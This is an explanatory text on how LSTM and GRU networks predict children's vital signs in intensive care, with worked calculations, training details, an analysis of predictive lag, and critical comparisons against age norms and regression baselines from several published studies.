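The LSTM carries two lists of numbers forward, the cell state c, which is its long-term memory, and the hidden state h. The forget gate f multiplies the old cell state. A value near 1 preserves that memory while a child's heart rate stays around the same level. After a nurse stops an adrenaline infusion, earlier readings are less useful for estimating the child's own heart rate, and a lower value would reduce their influence.

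The candidate c̃ is the content that a new row would add to the memory, and the input gate i controls how much of it is added. A single reading of 180 between two readings of 120 may come from a crying child or a loose sensor, and a small i keeps it from changing the memory much. The output gate o controls how much the memory affects the current prediction and the gates at the next row. For example, the memory of a heart operation could stay in the cell for hours but have little influence until the blood pressure drops.

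A GRU keeps only one list of numbers, its state. Its update gate z replaces the LSTM's forget and input gates, so a GRU can take in new content only by giving up the same share of the old. Its reset gate r controls how much of the old state goes into the proposed content. A GRU layer has three sets of weights instead of the LSTM's four, so it has a quarter fewer parameters.

(These descriptions show what gates can do. In a trained network with hundreds of cells, few gates will have a job as tidy as "ignore crying".)

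The training signal passing back along the cell state is multiplied at each step mainly by the forget gate's value, f. If f stays at 0.98, then 0.98⁴⁷, or 39 per cent, of the signal survives from row 48 back to row 1, compared with less than 0.003 per cent in the simple network. An LSTM still loses information when f is low, but it can learn to keep f high for information worth retaining.

This helps in practice. *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress* (2026) compares the three designs on the same monitoring data from ventilated adults. In 2,165 test patients, the AUC for predicting weakness of the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, was 0.764 for the simple network, 0.812 for the GRU and 0.845 for the LSTM. Having any memory at all also seems to help. In Aczon and colleagues' study of deaths, a neural network without memory had an AUC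 of 0.888, compared with 0.934 for the LSTM.

### One LSTM step by hand

Take an LSTM with a single memory cell whose only input is the heart rate. The child's heart rate has been near 145 bpm, and the earlier rows have left the cell state at 0.90 and the hidden state at 0.50. The next charted reading is 95 bpm, a z-score of −1. With invented weights, the step goes as follows:

f = σ(0.2x + 0.4h + 1.2) = σ(1.2) = 0.77

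i = σ(−0.4x + 0.4h − 1.6) = σ(−1.0) = 0.27

c̃ = tanh(x + 0.2h) = tanh(−0.9) = −0.72

new c = 0.77 × 0.90 + 0.27 × (−0.72) = 0.50

o = σ(0.5h + 0.75) = σ(1.0) = 0.73

new h = 0.73 × tanh(0.50) = 0.34

The candidate is strongly negative because the new reading is well below average. But the input gate lets in only about a quarter of the candidate, and the forget gate keeps about three-quarters of the old memory, so the cell state falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and remains positive.

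The output layer turns the hidden state into a prediction. To predict a number such as a heart rate, it takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, with no squeezing function because the prediction can fall outside the range 0 to 1. If the weight is 2 and the constant 0, the prediction before the new reading was 2 × 0.50 = 1.0, or 145 bpm. After the child's heart rate fell by 50 bpm, the prediction is 2 × 0.34 ≈ 0.67 (using the unrounded hidden state), or 137 bpm, a drop of 8 bpm.

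### The loss and training through time

Training needs a single number, the loss, that says how wrong the predictions are. For vital signs it is usually the mean squared error. The basic rule for improving a weight is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

where the slope is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases.

Suppose the child in the example had a discharge-acceptable heart rate of 116 bpm, which is a z-score of −0.16. The prediction of 0.67 is too high by 0.83, so the slope for the output weight is 2 × 0.83 × 0.34 = 0.56. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight drops from 2 to 1.94 and the prediction falls by about half a beat per minute. Training repeats such steps thousands of times over batches of patients.

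The slope of the loss is harder to compute for the weights inside the cell, because each one acts at every row. Backpropagation through time treats the network as a long chain with one copy of the cell per row. It computes the loss at the end of the chain, works backwards to find each copy's share of the slope, and adds the shares together, since all the copies have the same weights. The products of factors shrink the signal during this backward pass.

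### A target that stays the same for the whole stay

A child has one discharge-acceptable heart rate per stay, whether the network predicts it at hour 1 or at hour 40. Every row of the record therefore has a known right answer, and the loss can include an error from each of them. If the target is 116 bpm and the network predicts 145, 137 and 127 at three successive rows, the loss for those rows is

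(29² + 21² + 11²) / 3 ≈ 468

Training can score the network's predictions at every row of the patient's record or only at the last row. Scoring every row gives the early rows a much shorter path to an error. In a 48-row record, the error at row 5 travels back four steps to reach row 1, while the error at row 48 travels back 47. Scoring every row also trains the network to give a prediction at any time, which is how staff would use it. *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* used the same method for diagnoses, repeating the target at every step of training.

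The 4,320 training stays in the discharge study still contain only 4,320 heart-rate targets, even though the network is scored at every row. Early rows also have errors that no network could avoid, because the record contains little information at that point. Under squared error, the best prediction at row 1 is roughly the average discharge value for children who look similar on arrival. A well-trained network's predictions start there and move away as it reads more rows.

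Carlin and colleagues trained two otherwise identical LSTMs on the same stays, one on every row before medical discharge and the other on only the first 12 hours. When tested at hour 12, the first had the smaller error, with an RMSE of 16.4 bpm for heart rate against 18.1 for the second.

This is a little surprising, because the 12-hour network was trained on the same part of the record used in the test. Carlin and colleagues note that the other network learned whole trajectories, from admission to discharge, but don't explain further why that would help at hour 12. There are several plausible reasons.

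Children recover at different speeds. A child who has had a planned operation may be as well at hour 12 as a child with severe pneumonia is at hour 60. Because the network uses the same weights at every row of a record, training on hour 60 of many slow recoveries can improve its predictions for the first child at hour 12.

Later rows are also easier to learn from. Close to discharge, the current heart rate is a good guide to the discharge value, so the errors have a clearer pattern. From them, the network can learn which readings are reliable and how age or a running infusion should change the prediction, then apply this earlier in the stay. Later rows also add data, which makes the record harder for the network to memorise. With a median stay of 61 hours, a typical record before medical discharge is probably about four times as long as its first 12 hours.

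If the loss counts every row equally, a child who stays five days has far more influence on the weights than one who stays a day and a half. Carlin and colleagues don't report in the preprint whether they corrected for this, for instance by averaging the loss within each stay first, but the longer scheme still performed better.

Training another network on rows drawn from the whole stay, but only as many as the first 12 hours contain, would help separate these explanations. It would show whether the variety of the later rows matters or just their number. Repeating both schemes from several random starting points would also help, since two LSTMs with the same settings end up slightly different.

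### Size, dropout and other settings

Hyperparameters are numbers that researchers set before training starts, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Carlin and colleagues say only that they chose theirs on the validation set, but three other studies list theirs in detail. In the first study, Ledbetter and colleagues predicted death in the Los Angeles unit. In *Predicting High-Flow Nasal Cannula Failure in an ICU*, Pappy, Wetzel and colleagues (2021) used the same unit's records to predict which children on high-flow oxygen, delivered through tubes in the nose, would need stronger breathing support within a day. In the third, Islam and colleagues forecast five vital signs an hour ahead in adults.

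| Setting | Death in the unit (2020) | Failure of nasal oxygen (2021) | Vital signs in an hour (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 7,663 stays | 455 treatments | first 70% of each of 8,000 stays |
| Units in each LSTM layer | 128, 256, 128 | 128, 256, 128 | 64 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00096 | 0.001 |
| Patients or sequences per batch | 32 | 12 | 32 |
| Dropout | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

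The two Los Angeles networks have the same layers, but their learning rates differ by a factor of almost 100, so settings that work for one task are little more than a starting point for another.

More units and layers let a network represent more complicated patterns, and they also make it easier to memorise patients. An LSTM layer has

4 × units × (inputs + units + 1)

adjustable numbers. With the 517 inputs that Pappy and colleagues used, their three layers come to about 920,000, for 455 training treatments. Two hours after the oxygen started, their plain LSTM had an AUC of 0.68, below the 0.71 of a logistic regression on the same variables. It improved to 0.73 when they took its first layer from a network already trained on more than 9,000 stays to predict death, a technique called transfer learning. Their best model, at 0.78, combined this with two other methods, one of which was averaging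 the predictions of 20 networks with different random starts. (The test set had only 42 failures, so gaps of a few hundredths are uncertain.) For a hospital with a few hundred suitable patients, a smaller network or a borrowed layer is likely to be worth more than a clever design.

Islam and colleagues varied one setting at a time and measured errors on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest training values of each vital sign. An LSTM had an RMSE of 0.097 with 32 units, 0.082 with 64, 0.084 with 128 and 0.088 with 256. Training with 256 units took nearly three times as long as with 64. A GRU with 64 units reached 0.094 in about two-thirds of the LSTM's training time. Using the last 10 hours of data as input gave the lowest error, compared with 0.121 for 3 hours and 0.089 for 20 hours.

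Dropout switches off a random share of the units at each training step, which stops the network from relying on any one of them. The LSTM's error was lowest with a fifth of the units off. It was 0.091 without dropout and 0.096 with half the units off. The learning rate also works best at an intermediate value, since large steps overshoot and small ones take too long. Islam and colleagues halved the rate whenever the validation error stopped falling, which gave an error of 0.082, compared with 0.088 for a fixed rate.

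Early stopping ends training when the validation error has not improved for a set number of passes through the data, 15 in this case. Ledbetter and colleagues used a similar method, saving the weights from whichever pass scored best on the validation set. Both are simple ways to guard against memorising the training data, but with a small validation set the best pass may have scored best by chance.

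These comparisons are uncertain because each setting was run only once, and ten runs of the chosen LSTM gave a confidence interval of ±0.004. So 32 units are probably too few, but it is unclear whether 64 or 128 is better. The training and test data also came from the same patients at different times, and Islam and colleagues filled some gaps of two to six hours by drawing a line to the next reading, which is the leak described earlier. A network that memorises a patient's usual level scores better on this test, so the best size for new patients could be smaller.

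### One network or one for each vital sign

Each of Carlin and colleagues' networks predicts heart rate, systolic pressure and diastolic pressure together, using one shared memory and a separate list of output weights for each. Much of the information the memory needs to store, such as how sick the child is and which drugs are running, is relevant to all three. Sharing the memory also makes it harder for the network to memorise any one target.

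The drawback of predicting several vital signs with one network is that fitting one can worsen the fit to another. In raw units, a heart-rate error of 16 bpm adds 256 to a squared loss and a diastolic error of 9 mm Hg adds 81, so training would mostly reduce the heart-rate error. Rescaling the targets to z-scores fixes most of that. But the validation error may reach its lowest point after a different training pass for each vital sign, and a single network has to stop training on all of them at once. If only one vital sign matters for care, a separate network for it is easy to justify, and with a few thousand stays it takes little extra computing time.

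Islam and colleagues found that removing breathing rate from the LSTM's five input variables raised its error by 14.6 per cent, while removing diastolic pressure raised it by 2.4 per cent. They conclude that the variables carry complementary information. That may be right, but the network apparently still had to predict the vital sign whose history it had lost, and this alone would raise the average error. Separate errors for the other four vital signs would show whether they also became harder to predict.

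### Why an LSTM can respond late

In the worked example, the heart rate dropped by 50 bpm and the prediction by 8. If the next four rows also show 95 bpm, the same cell predicts 127, then 119, 113 and 110. With a row every 15 minutes, the prediction takes an hour to fall from 137 to 110. Ledbetter and colleagues call this delay predictive lag.

The network responds slowly to sudden changes partly because of how its cell updates. The new memory is a blend of the old memory and the new content, much like a moving average, and in a network with three layers each layer does its own blending. Training also favors gradual changes in the predictions, because many sudden jumps in a chart are brief or wrong, and a network that followed all of them would have a larger average error. Engineers have known about this trade-off between smoothing and speed since Kalman's work on filters in 1960. Ledbetter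 and colleagues point out that the start of a stay is a special case, because the memory holds the same fixed values for every child and the first few rows of data must overcome them.

Average error can hide the lag. For example, if one of 20 patients with 100 readings each has a sudden drop like the one above, a network that is slow to respond might miss by 3 bpm on every reading except the four after the drop, where it misses by 42, 32, 24 and 18 bpm. Its average error would be about 3.05 bpm, lower than that of a network that responds quickly but misses by 4.1 bpm every time.

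| | Slow network | Quick network |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, all 20 patients | 3.1 bpm | 4.1 bpm |
| RMSE, all 20 patients | 3.3 bpm | 4.1 bpm |
| MAE, the four readings after the drop | 29 bpm | 4.1 bpm |

The slow network scores better on both averages, although it is useless in the hour when it is most needed. Even RMSE doesn't show the problem, because so few readings follow a drop.

### Feeding each row several times

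Ledbetter and colleagues tried a simple remedy that they call input perseveration. They feed each row to the network k times before moving on to the next, so the gates get k chances to update the memory. During training all k predictions count in the loss, but in use only the last one reaches the clinician. In the worked example, with k = 5, the prediction after the first reading of 95 would be 110 instead of 137. (A real network trained this way would learn different weights, so the example shows only the mechanism.)

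Forward filling already repeats some values by accident. Whenever staff chart something else, the new row contains a copy of the last heart rate. An ordinary LSTM may therefore catch up with a fall in heart rate faster if a nurse charts five other things in the next ten minutes.

The experiment used 12,826 stays from 2009 to 2019, of which 3.7 per cent ended in death. Ledbetter and colleagues trained LSTMs with k from 1 to 5 to predict the probability of survival at every row. They also trained an ordinary LSTM with an attention layer, which weights all the network's earlier states. They masked later rows so that the network could not use future data.

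To measure responsiveness, they picked out rows that showed a sudden deterioration. These included the largest 5, 1 or 0.5 per cent of falls in heart rate between consecutive readings (drops of at least 19, 32 and 37 per cent), similar falls in blood pressure or consciousness, and sharp rises in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney trouble. They then measured how far the predicted survival there moved from the previous row, in either direction. It moved two to three times as far with k = 5 as with k = 1.

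In one child who later died, the consciousness score fell from 7 to 4. The ordinary network's survival estimate fell from 0.76 to 0.70, while the k = 5 network's fell from 0.69 to 0.50. In the two children whose curves are shown, including this one, the ordinary network lagged behind the k = 5 network by about one to two hours.

The repeated rows also helped early in the stay, raising the AUC one hour after admission from 0.766 to 0.832. The gain was small at hour 12 (0.914 against 0.919) and almost nothing at hour 24. The attention layer didn't help. Its AUC was 0.734 at the first hour, and its predictions generally changed less than the ordinary network's at the sudden events.

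The early AUC is the most convincing result because the movement measure counts any change as a response, even one in the wrong direction, and Ledbetter and colleagues applied it only at the sudden events. A network whose predictions fluctuated more at all times would also score well. The unchanged AUC at later hours makes it unlikely that this alone explains the result, but a comparison with quiet periods would have tested it directly.

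They also acknowledge some limits. Repeating rows lengthens the sequence, which could shorten the network's useful memory, and they did not test this fully. The study covers one outcome at one hospital. The extra computing is no obstacle, since a prediction took about 150 milliseconds with k = 5, compared with 30 without repetition.

Researchers outside medicine had already studied processing each input more than once. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network learn how many steps to spend on each input. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that a fixed number of repeats did as well or better on two artificial puzzles. An LSTM could not learn to keep a running sum of numbers when it read each input once or twice, but could when it read each input three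 times. Too many repeats made training unstable, and Fojo and colleagues left open why repetition helps. In their nasal-oxygen study, Pappy and colleagues fed each row to the network three times. This raised the plain LSTM's AUC at two hours from 0.68 to 0.73, but added only 0.02 when the LSTM reused a layer from the larger network.

Lag matters less when the network predicts discharge values. The target is constant, so one unusual reading should not move the prediction much, and a memory that changes slowly is close to what we want. The slow start is also mostly over by hour 12, if the results for deaths apply here too. Lag is a bigger problem for a network that forecasts blood pressure for the next hour, because its target keeps changing.

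### What later work uses instead

The most direct alternative is to predict the change and add it to the latest value. In the example, a network that predicts a change of −2 bpm after the reading of 95 gives 93, so the forecast isn't pulled back toward the old level of 145. A predicted change of zero gives the last-value forecast. Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Learning response-aware patient dynamics for respiratory support*, do this for 50 variables over six hours in adults on oxygen or breathing support. At each hour, their model also feeds the predicted change back into its memory as a separate input, so the next step has the direction of change as well as the level.

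In the validation patients, the model's RMSE was 6 per cent below that of a last-value forecast on all targets, and 10 per cent below on the 2 to 3 per cent of targets that had moved by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. At a second hospital, the reductions were 2 and 4 per cent, respectively.

Scoring the targets that moved separately is useful, but it makes every model look better against the last-value forecast, which is by definition wrong on all of them. An ordinary GRU that also received the treatments is a fairer comparison. It was 8 per cent better than the last value on the moving targets in validation and tied with the new model at the second hospital, so feeding the change back seems to add little so far.

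*Change Point--Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (2026) applies the same kind of scoring to blood pressure estimated from a light sensor on the skin. It uses an algorithm to find the points where the pressure shifts, then scores errors near dangerous pressures separately. Models calibrated to the individual patient still missed systolic pressure by about 11 to 14 mm Hg there. About 85 per cent of these unstable stretches came while the patient was receiving a drug that raises blood pressure, so staff are often adjusting treatment when a lagging estimate does the most harm.

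Replacing the recurrent network doesn't by itself remove the lag at turning points. *L-Drive* (2026) analyses models that have no memory and produce the whole forecast in one pass from a fixed window of past values, and these lag too. Just after a shift, the window still contains mostly old readings, and consecutive forecasts stay close together until those readings drop out.

*ICare-DT* (2026) describes a Transformer, a network that weighs all the earlier rows at once. The model rereads the patient's whole record every hour without being retrained. To test whether it used the new data, the researchers compared each updated forecast with the model's forecast from hour 6 for the same period. They also ran controls in which they withheld the patient's new data or replaced it with another patient's. If the updated forecast were no better than the controls, the model would be ignoring the new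 data, even if its average error was low. The test doesn't depend on the Transformer, so it would work equally well for an LSTM.

*Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) proposes penalizing models whose risk estimates swing sharply within ten minutes, because clinicians find such swings implausible and lose trust in the model. It also counts how often a risk estimate crosses the alarm threshold. The penalty for swings could apply to the jumps that Ledbetter and colleagues wanted, at least on monitor data, since rows in a chart are usually more than ten minutes apart. A fair score would compare how much a prediction moves when the patient's condition changes with how much it moves when the condition is stable.

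## Comparing the network with age norms and regression

Carlin and colleagues tested their two LSTMs against two simpler predictions based only on a child's age. One is the age norm, and the other is a regression curve they fitted to children leaving their unit. Norms can be wrong because they describe healthy children and because children of the same age differ. The regression fixes only the first problem, so a personal prediction has to reduce the error that remains.

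### Predicting from age alone

The norms came from two medical textbooks and a 2004 American report on high blood pressure in children. For each age, Carlin and colleagues used the mean of the published range as the prediction. This stretches the purpose of such ranges, which is to flag abnormal readings. For example, American resuscitation guidance gives 60 to 140 bpm as normal for ages two to ten, according to *Heart Rate and Body Temperature Relationship in Children Admitted to PICU* (Lu, Le and colleagues, 2025). The middle of that range is 100 bpm for both a two-year-old and a nine-year-old, although Fleming and colleagues put the median for healthy two-year-olds at 113.

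Published ranges also differ. Royal Children's Hospital Melbourne's *Acceptable ranges for physiological variables*, a guideline for unwell children, calls the published values "quite disparate" and attributes this to different populations and ways of measuring. The error in the discharge study therefore applies to one particular set of norms. The chart by Fleming and colleagues might have had a somewhat smaller error, but Carlin and colleagues cite it without testing it.

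The regression predicts each vital sign from the child's age, a, with a fifth-order polynomial:

predicted value = b₀ + b₁a + b₂a² + b₃a³ + b₄a⁴ + b₅a⁵

The six constants come from the discharge-acceptable values of the 4,320 training stays. Carlin and colleagues tried polynomials of different orders and chose the fifth order as the best compromise between missing the trend and fitting the quirks of individual children.

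The heart-rate norms are 10 to 25 bpm below this curve at every age. The systolic blood pressure norms are up to 9 mm Hg below the curve before age six and 4 to 9 above it after age 12. The diastolic norms are 3 to 11 mm Hg below it before age six and 2 to 9 above it afterwards. A doctor who aimed for the norm would therefore raise a teenager's blood pressure above the level that teenagers usually had when they left this unit.

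Eytan and colleagues offer a possible reason. Most studies of blood pressure in healthy children aimed to define high blood pressure, and they measured children who were sitting or up and about. Patients in intensive care are usually lying down, and many are sedated.

### Curves from other groups of sick children

Eytan and colleagues found raised heart rates in Toronto too, but their curves cover the whole stay, including its worst hours, while the Los Angeles curve covers only the hours before discharge. Doctors can use the Toronto curves to judge whether a heart rate is unusual for the unit, but the curves would probably be too high as a guide to readiness for discharge.

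Lu and colleagues studied heart rate in 4,007 children admitted to a Montreal unit between 2018 and 2022. They used only readings from the first four days of each stay, taken while the child was calm and not receiving drugs that change the heart rate. At temperatures from 37 to 37.9 °C, linear formulas based on age and temperature explained 31 to 36 per cent of the variation in heart rate. The formulas' mean squared errors correspond to an RMSE of 24 to 25 bpm.

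Some of the unexplained variation comes from the formulas themselves, because heart rate drops steeply in the first years of life and then levels off, and a straight line can't fit that pattern. A more flexible model, built from many small decision trees, did better. But critically ill children of the same age differ a great deal even when agitation and heart drugs have little influence, which leaves much of the variation for a prediction based on the individual patient to explain.

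The raised heart rate may be fairly short-lived. *Towards evidence based vital sign reference ranges* has centile charts from 66,356 admissions to a British children's hospital, based on measurements at discharge from the hospital, not from intensive care. The standard British ranges matched these children's heart rates well, but not their blood pressure or breathing rates. Most of the children had probably never been in intensive care, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a curve for one point in a child's recovery shouldn't be used at another.

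### How much the network added

The journal version, *Predicting individual physiologically acceptable states at discharge* (2018), reports the following MAEs for predictions made 12 hours after admission.

| | Heart rate (bpm) | Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | Diastolic pressure (mm Hg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age norms | 21.0 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Regression on age | 15.4 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Recurrent network | 12.3 | 7.6 | 7.0 |

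Total improvement runs from the norms to the network. For heart rate, the regression's share of it is

(21.0 − 15.4) / (21.0 − 12.3) = 5.6 / 8.7 ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28 per cent for systolic pressure and 56 per cent for diastolic pressure. The network accounts for the remaining 36 per cent of the gain for heart rate, 72 per cent for systolic pressure and 44 per cent for diastolic pressure. So most of the gain for heart rate required only a hospital's own discharge records and the child's age. The regression helped much less for systolic pressure because the norms had a smaller consistent error to correct.

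The preprint gives the RMSE and MAE for 1,160 test stays, with separate results for the two ways of training the network. In this table, the MAE is in brackets after the RMSE.

| | Heart rate (bpm) | Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | Diastolic pressure (mm Hg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age norms | 25.9 (21.2) | 13.4 (10.7) | 13.0 (10.4) |
| Regression on age | 19.1 (15.3) | 12.3 (9.7) | 10.8 (8.5) |
| LSTM trained on the first 12 hours | 18.1 (14.5) | 10.1 (8.0) | 9.1 (7.2) |
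| LSTM trained on all rows before medical discharge | 16.4 (12.9) | 9.9 (7.8) | 9.0 (7.0) |

(The misprinted RMSE formula in the preprint can't have produced these figures, since it would turn the LSTM's 16.4 bpm into about 0.5.)

The RMSEs make it possible to estimate how far the norms are from the curve. If the curve has no consistent error at any age, then

norm's squared error ≈ curve's squared error + average squared gap between them

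The difference between the squared heart-rate errors is 25.9² − 19.1² = 306, and its square root is 17.5 bpm. This is within the 10 to 25 bpm gap between the two lines, so the norms' extra error is simply an offset. A unit could remove it by adding the right number of beats to its chart at each age.

The whole-record LSTM cut the regression's squared heart-rate error by 26 per cent:

1 − 16.4² / 19.1² = 1 − 269 / 365 ≈ 0.26

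The cuts in error were 35 per cent for systolic pressure and 31 per cent for diastolic pressure. Carlin and colleagues describe significance tests of each method against the norms, but the more important comparison here is between the network and the regression. The network's lead over the regression is too large to be chance. The spread of the errors can be calculated from the RMSE and MAE, and it gives a standard error of less than 0.5 bpm for the 2.4 bpm difference in heart-rate MAE.

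The choice of training rows mattered much more for heart rate than for blood pressure. The LSTM trained on the first 12 hours had a squared error only 10 per cent lower than the regression's for heart rate, but 33 and 29 per cent lower for the two pressures, almost as large a reduction as the other LSTM achieved. A likely reason is that a child's blood pressure soon after admission already resembles the pressure at discharge, while a heart rate raised by acute illness has to come down first, so the later rows, which show recovery, help more with heart rate.

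Little of the remaining error comes from noise in the target. In the earlier example, a discharge heart rate averaged from nine independent readings was off by about 4 bpm, which accounts for only 16 of the squared error of 269. Real readings are correlated with their neighbours, so the noise in the average is probably larger, but not by enough to make 16.4 bpm the best achievable error.

### Which children benefited

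The preprint breaks the heart-rate MAE down by age.

| Age | Test stays | Norms | Regression | LSTM, first 12 hours | LSTM, all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 10 | 19.8 | 10.0 | 20.8 | 11.9 |
| 1–11 months | 169 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 12.3 |
| 1–2 years | 186 | 21.2 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| 3–4 years | 91 | 18.7 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 14.4 |
| 5–6 years | 59 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
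| 7–9 years | 142 | 20.7 | 14.0 | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| 10 years and over | 503 | 22.3 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 13.6 |

For children aged ten and over, the whole-record LSTM's error was 3.8 bpm smaller than the regression's. For younger children it was about 1.2 bpm smaller on average, which few doctors would notice. The older group made up 43 per cent of the test stays but accounted for about 70 per cent of the LSTM's overall advantage.

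In the ten infants under a month old, the regression did better than both LSTMs. Its 1.9 bpm advantage over the whole-record LSTM is weak evidence, since a single infant could produce it if the network's error were 19 bpm larger than the regression's. The LSTM trained on 12 hours had twice the regression's error, which is harder to dismiss. That LSTM had only 36 patients of this age in its training set, whereas the regression can also use data from thousands of older children to fit the same curve. Rescaling the inputs without regard to age, as the group did in other work, may also have made the task harder.

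The regression probably scored well by luck, though. In the chart by Fleming and colleagues, median heart rate rises for about a month after birth before it falls, and a smooth polynomial covering all of childhood can't fit such a short rise.

The breakdown by diagnosis helps explain the gain in older children. The preprint covers four common diagnoses, including acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs, and brain neoplasm, a brain tumour. These are the heart-rate MAEs for each diagnosis.

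| Diagnosis | Test stays | Norms | Regression | LSTM, first 12 hours | LSTM, all rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine-curve disorders | 118 | 31.7 | 19.0 | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| ARDS | 78 | 21.8 | 14.4 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| Brain tumour | 70 | 15.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 | 13.9 |
| Sepsis | 68 | 23.3 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 12.8 |

Carlin and colleagues expected diseases that affect the whole body, such as sepsis and ARDS, to move the heart rate further from normal than a local disease such as a brain tumour. The age norms' errors for these three diagnoses fit that idea. But the largest error is for spinal curvature disorders, which do not affect the whole body. The after-effects of surgery are a more likely cause of that error.

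For children with brain tumours, the age norms' error in predicting heart rate was 2 bpm lower than the regression's. The regression curve is an average over whichever diagnoses the unit treats, and other children's illnesses raise it. Many of the children with brain tumours presumably left intensive care with a heart rate close to that of healthy children, so the regression's predictions were too high.

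The whole-record LSTM beat the regression by 5.0 bpm for spine-curve disorders and 4.0 for brain tumours, but by only about 1.4 for ARDS and sepsis. The age curve was least accurate for the first two diagnoses, probably too low for the spine patients and too high for the children with tumours. They accounted for 16 per cent of the test stays and about a third of the LSTM's total gain. Much of that gain could come from the LSTM recognising the type of patient, for example from the drugs given after an operation. A regression with one extra constant for each diagnosis would correct the same offset without reading a sequence.

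Carlin and colleagues also divided the children into quarters by PIM2, a score that uses information gathered around admission to estimate the risk of death. The whole-record LSTM's heart-rate MAE was lower than the regression's by 3.0, 2.6 and 2.7 bpm in the three less sick quarters and by 1.3 bpm in the sickest. The smaller gain in the sickest quarter is disappointing because personal targets would be most useful for those children.

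The sickest children are probably further from discharge at hour 12, so their records contain fewer clues to their state at discharge. The least sick are the most likely to have been ready to leave before hour 12, so their records may already have included part of what the network had to predict. That overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM trained on 12 hours had the same records at the same hour and gained only 1.0 bpm in the least sick quarter.

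For systolic pressure, the network's gain was more even. It beat the regression by 1.1 to 2.3 mm Hg in every age group and by 1.6 to 2.1 mm Hg in every quarter of severity. The regression did no better than the norms between ages 6 and 11. At ages 3 to 5, its diastolic MAE was 9.7 mm Hg, compared with 9.2 mm Hg for the norms, so the polynomial fits poorly there.

Carlin and colleagues write that the whole-record LSTM outperformed the LSTM trained on 12 hours in all comparisons. This is true for heart rate, but for diastolic pressure the 12-hour LSTM had a lower MAE in ARDS (6.5 against 7.0 mm Hg) and in sepsis (7.7 against 8.0). Neither difference means much, because there were only 78 ARDS stays and 68 sepsis stays.

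### The missing comparator

The regression used one variable, while the network used 375 variables in every row up to hour 12. The network's advantage could therefore come from its memory of the sequence, its ability to combine variables in complicated ways, or simply its access to the child's own heart rate. Only the first would justify using a recurrent network, although any of them would justify collecting the data.

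A regression on age plus the child's own early readings would help to tell them apart. For heart rate, it could be as simple as

prediction = curve(age) + w × (child's average in the first 12 hours − usual average at that age)

The weight w comes from the training set. Suppose the curve gives 100 bpm at discharge for a ten-year-old, children of that age usually average 110 in their first 12 hours, this child averages 130, and w is 0.5. The prediction is 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 bpm. A w of 0 would give the plain age curve, and a w of 1 would assume that the child stays 20 bpm above the others all the way to discharge. (The last-value forecast is simpler still and would also be worth testing.)

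Adding one variable to a linear regression cuts its squared error by r², where r is the correlation between the new variable and what the old regression left unexplained. To match the whole-record LSTM's 26 per cent cut, this regression would need a correlation of √0.26 ≈ 0.51 between the child's early deviation from the usual heart rate and the deviation at discharge. The correlation would need to be about 0.59 for systolic pressure and 0.55 for diastolic pressure. Correlations of this size are plausible for two measurements of the same child a few days apart.

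The preprint does not report those correlations or include such a regression. The journal version's abstract lists the same three methods (norms, regression and network), and its regression has almost the same errors as the preprint's age curve.

The LSTM trained on 12 hours gives some indirect evidence of how well a simple regression would do, because it had every reading the regression would use. For heart rate, it barely beat the age curve, either because early heart rates are a weak guide to the final one or because the LSTM made poor use of them, as a large network trained on a few thousand targets might. For blood pressure, it did nearly as well as the LSTM trained on the whole record, so the early record must contain most of the useful information. A simple regression on early readings therefore seems more likely to match the network for blood pressure than for heart rate.

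A fuller comparison would use a series of methods, each adding one component to the one before. The MAEs here are from the preprint, and a dash marks a method it does not include.

| Method | Inputs | Heart-rate MAE (bpm) |
|---|---|---|
| Age norm | Age | 21.2 |
| Age curve from discharged children | Age | 15.3 |
| Age curve plus own readings | Age and the child's vital signs to hour 12 | – |
| Linear regression | All 375 variables, latest row | – |
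| Network without memory | All 375 variables, latest row | – |
| LSTM, all training rows | All 375 variables, every row to hour 12 | 12.9 |

All three missing methods were feasible, since Aczon and colleagues and Ho and colleagues, in the same group, had already used logistic regression and networks without memory for comparison in their studies of deaths.

### Giving the regression the same data

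The Los Angeles group used a fairer design in a later study of breathing support, *Development of a deep learning model that predicts Bi-level positive airway pressure* (Im, Laksana and colleagues, 2022). They studied children on BIPAP, a treatment that supports breathing through a mask, with a higher pressure for inhaling than for exhaling. Some of these children get worse anyway and need a breathing tube, and a long delay in placing it may harm them. They aimed to predict, at each new entry in the record, whether the child would need a tube within 48 hours of coming off BIPAP.

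The data were 630 BIPAP sessions from 2010 to 2020, of which 175 (27.7 per cent) failed. Im and colleagues set aside a fifth for testing and kept all of a child's sessions together. They compared four methods:

- the ratio of oxygen saturation to the share of oxygen in the air supplied, which doctors already use
- a logistic regression on a handful of measurements adapted from a bedside score for adults, such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity
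- a logistic regression on 301 variables from the record
- an LSTM on the same 301 variables

Any difference in performance between the two regressions comes from the larger one's extra variables. The larger regression and the LSTM use the same variables, so a difference between them must come from the LSTM's memory of earlier rows or its ability to combine variables in non-linear ways. Separating those two effects would require a network without memory.

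The LSTM had the highest AUC at every hour from 1 to 24, including 0.81 at hour 6 and 0.84 at hour 24. In children with low oxygen for the support they were getting, its AUC reached 0.88 at hour 6, and it was the only method that did better in this group than in the whole set. At a threshold where half of the alarms were false, it detected nearly 80 per cent of the failures at hour 6. At a threshold that gave no false alarms, it detected seven failures, about a quarter of the total, a median of 44 hours before the child was intubated. Every other method gave at least one false alarm at any threshold that detected as many.

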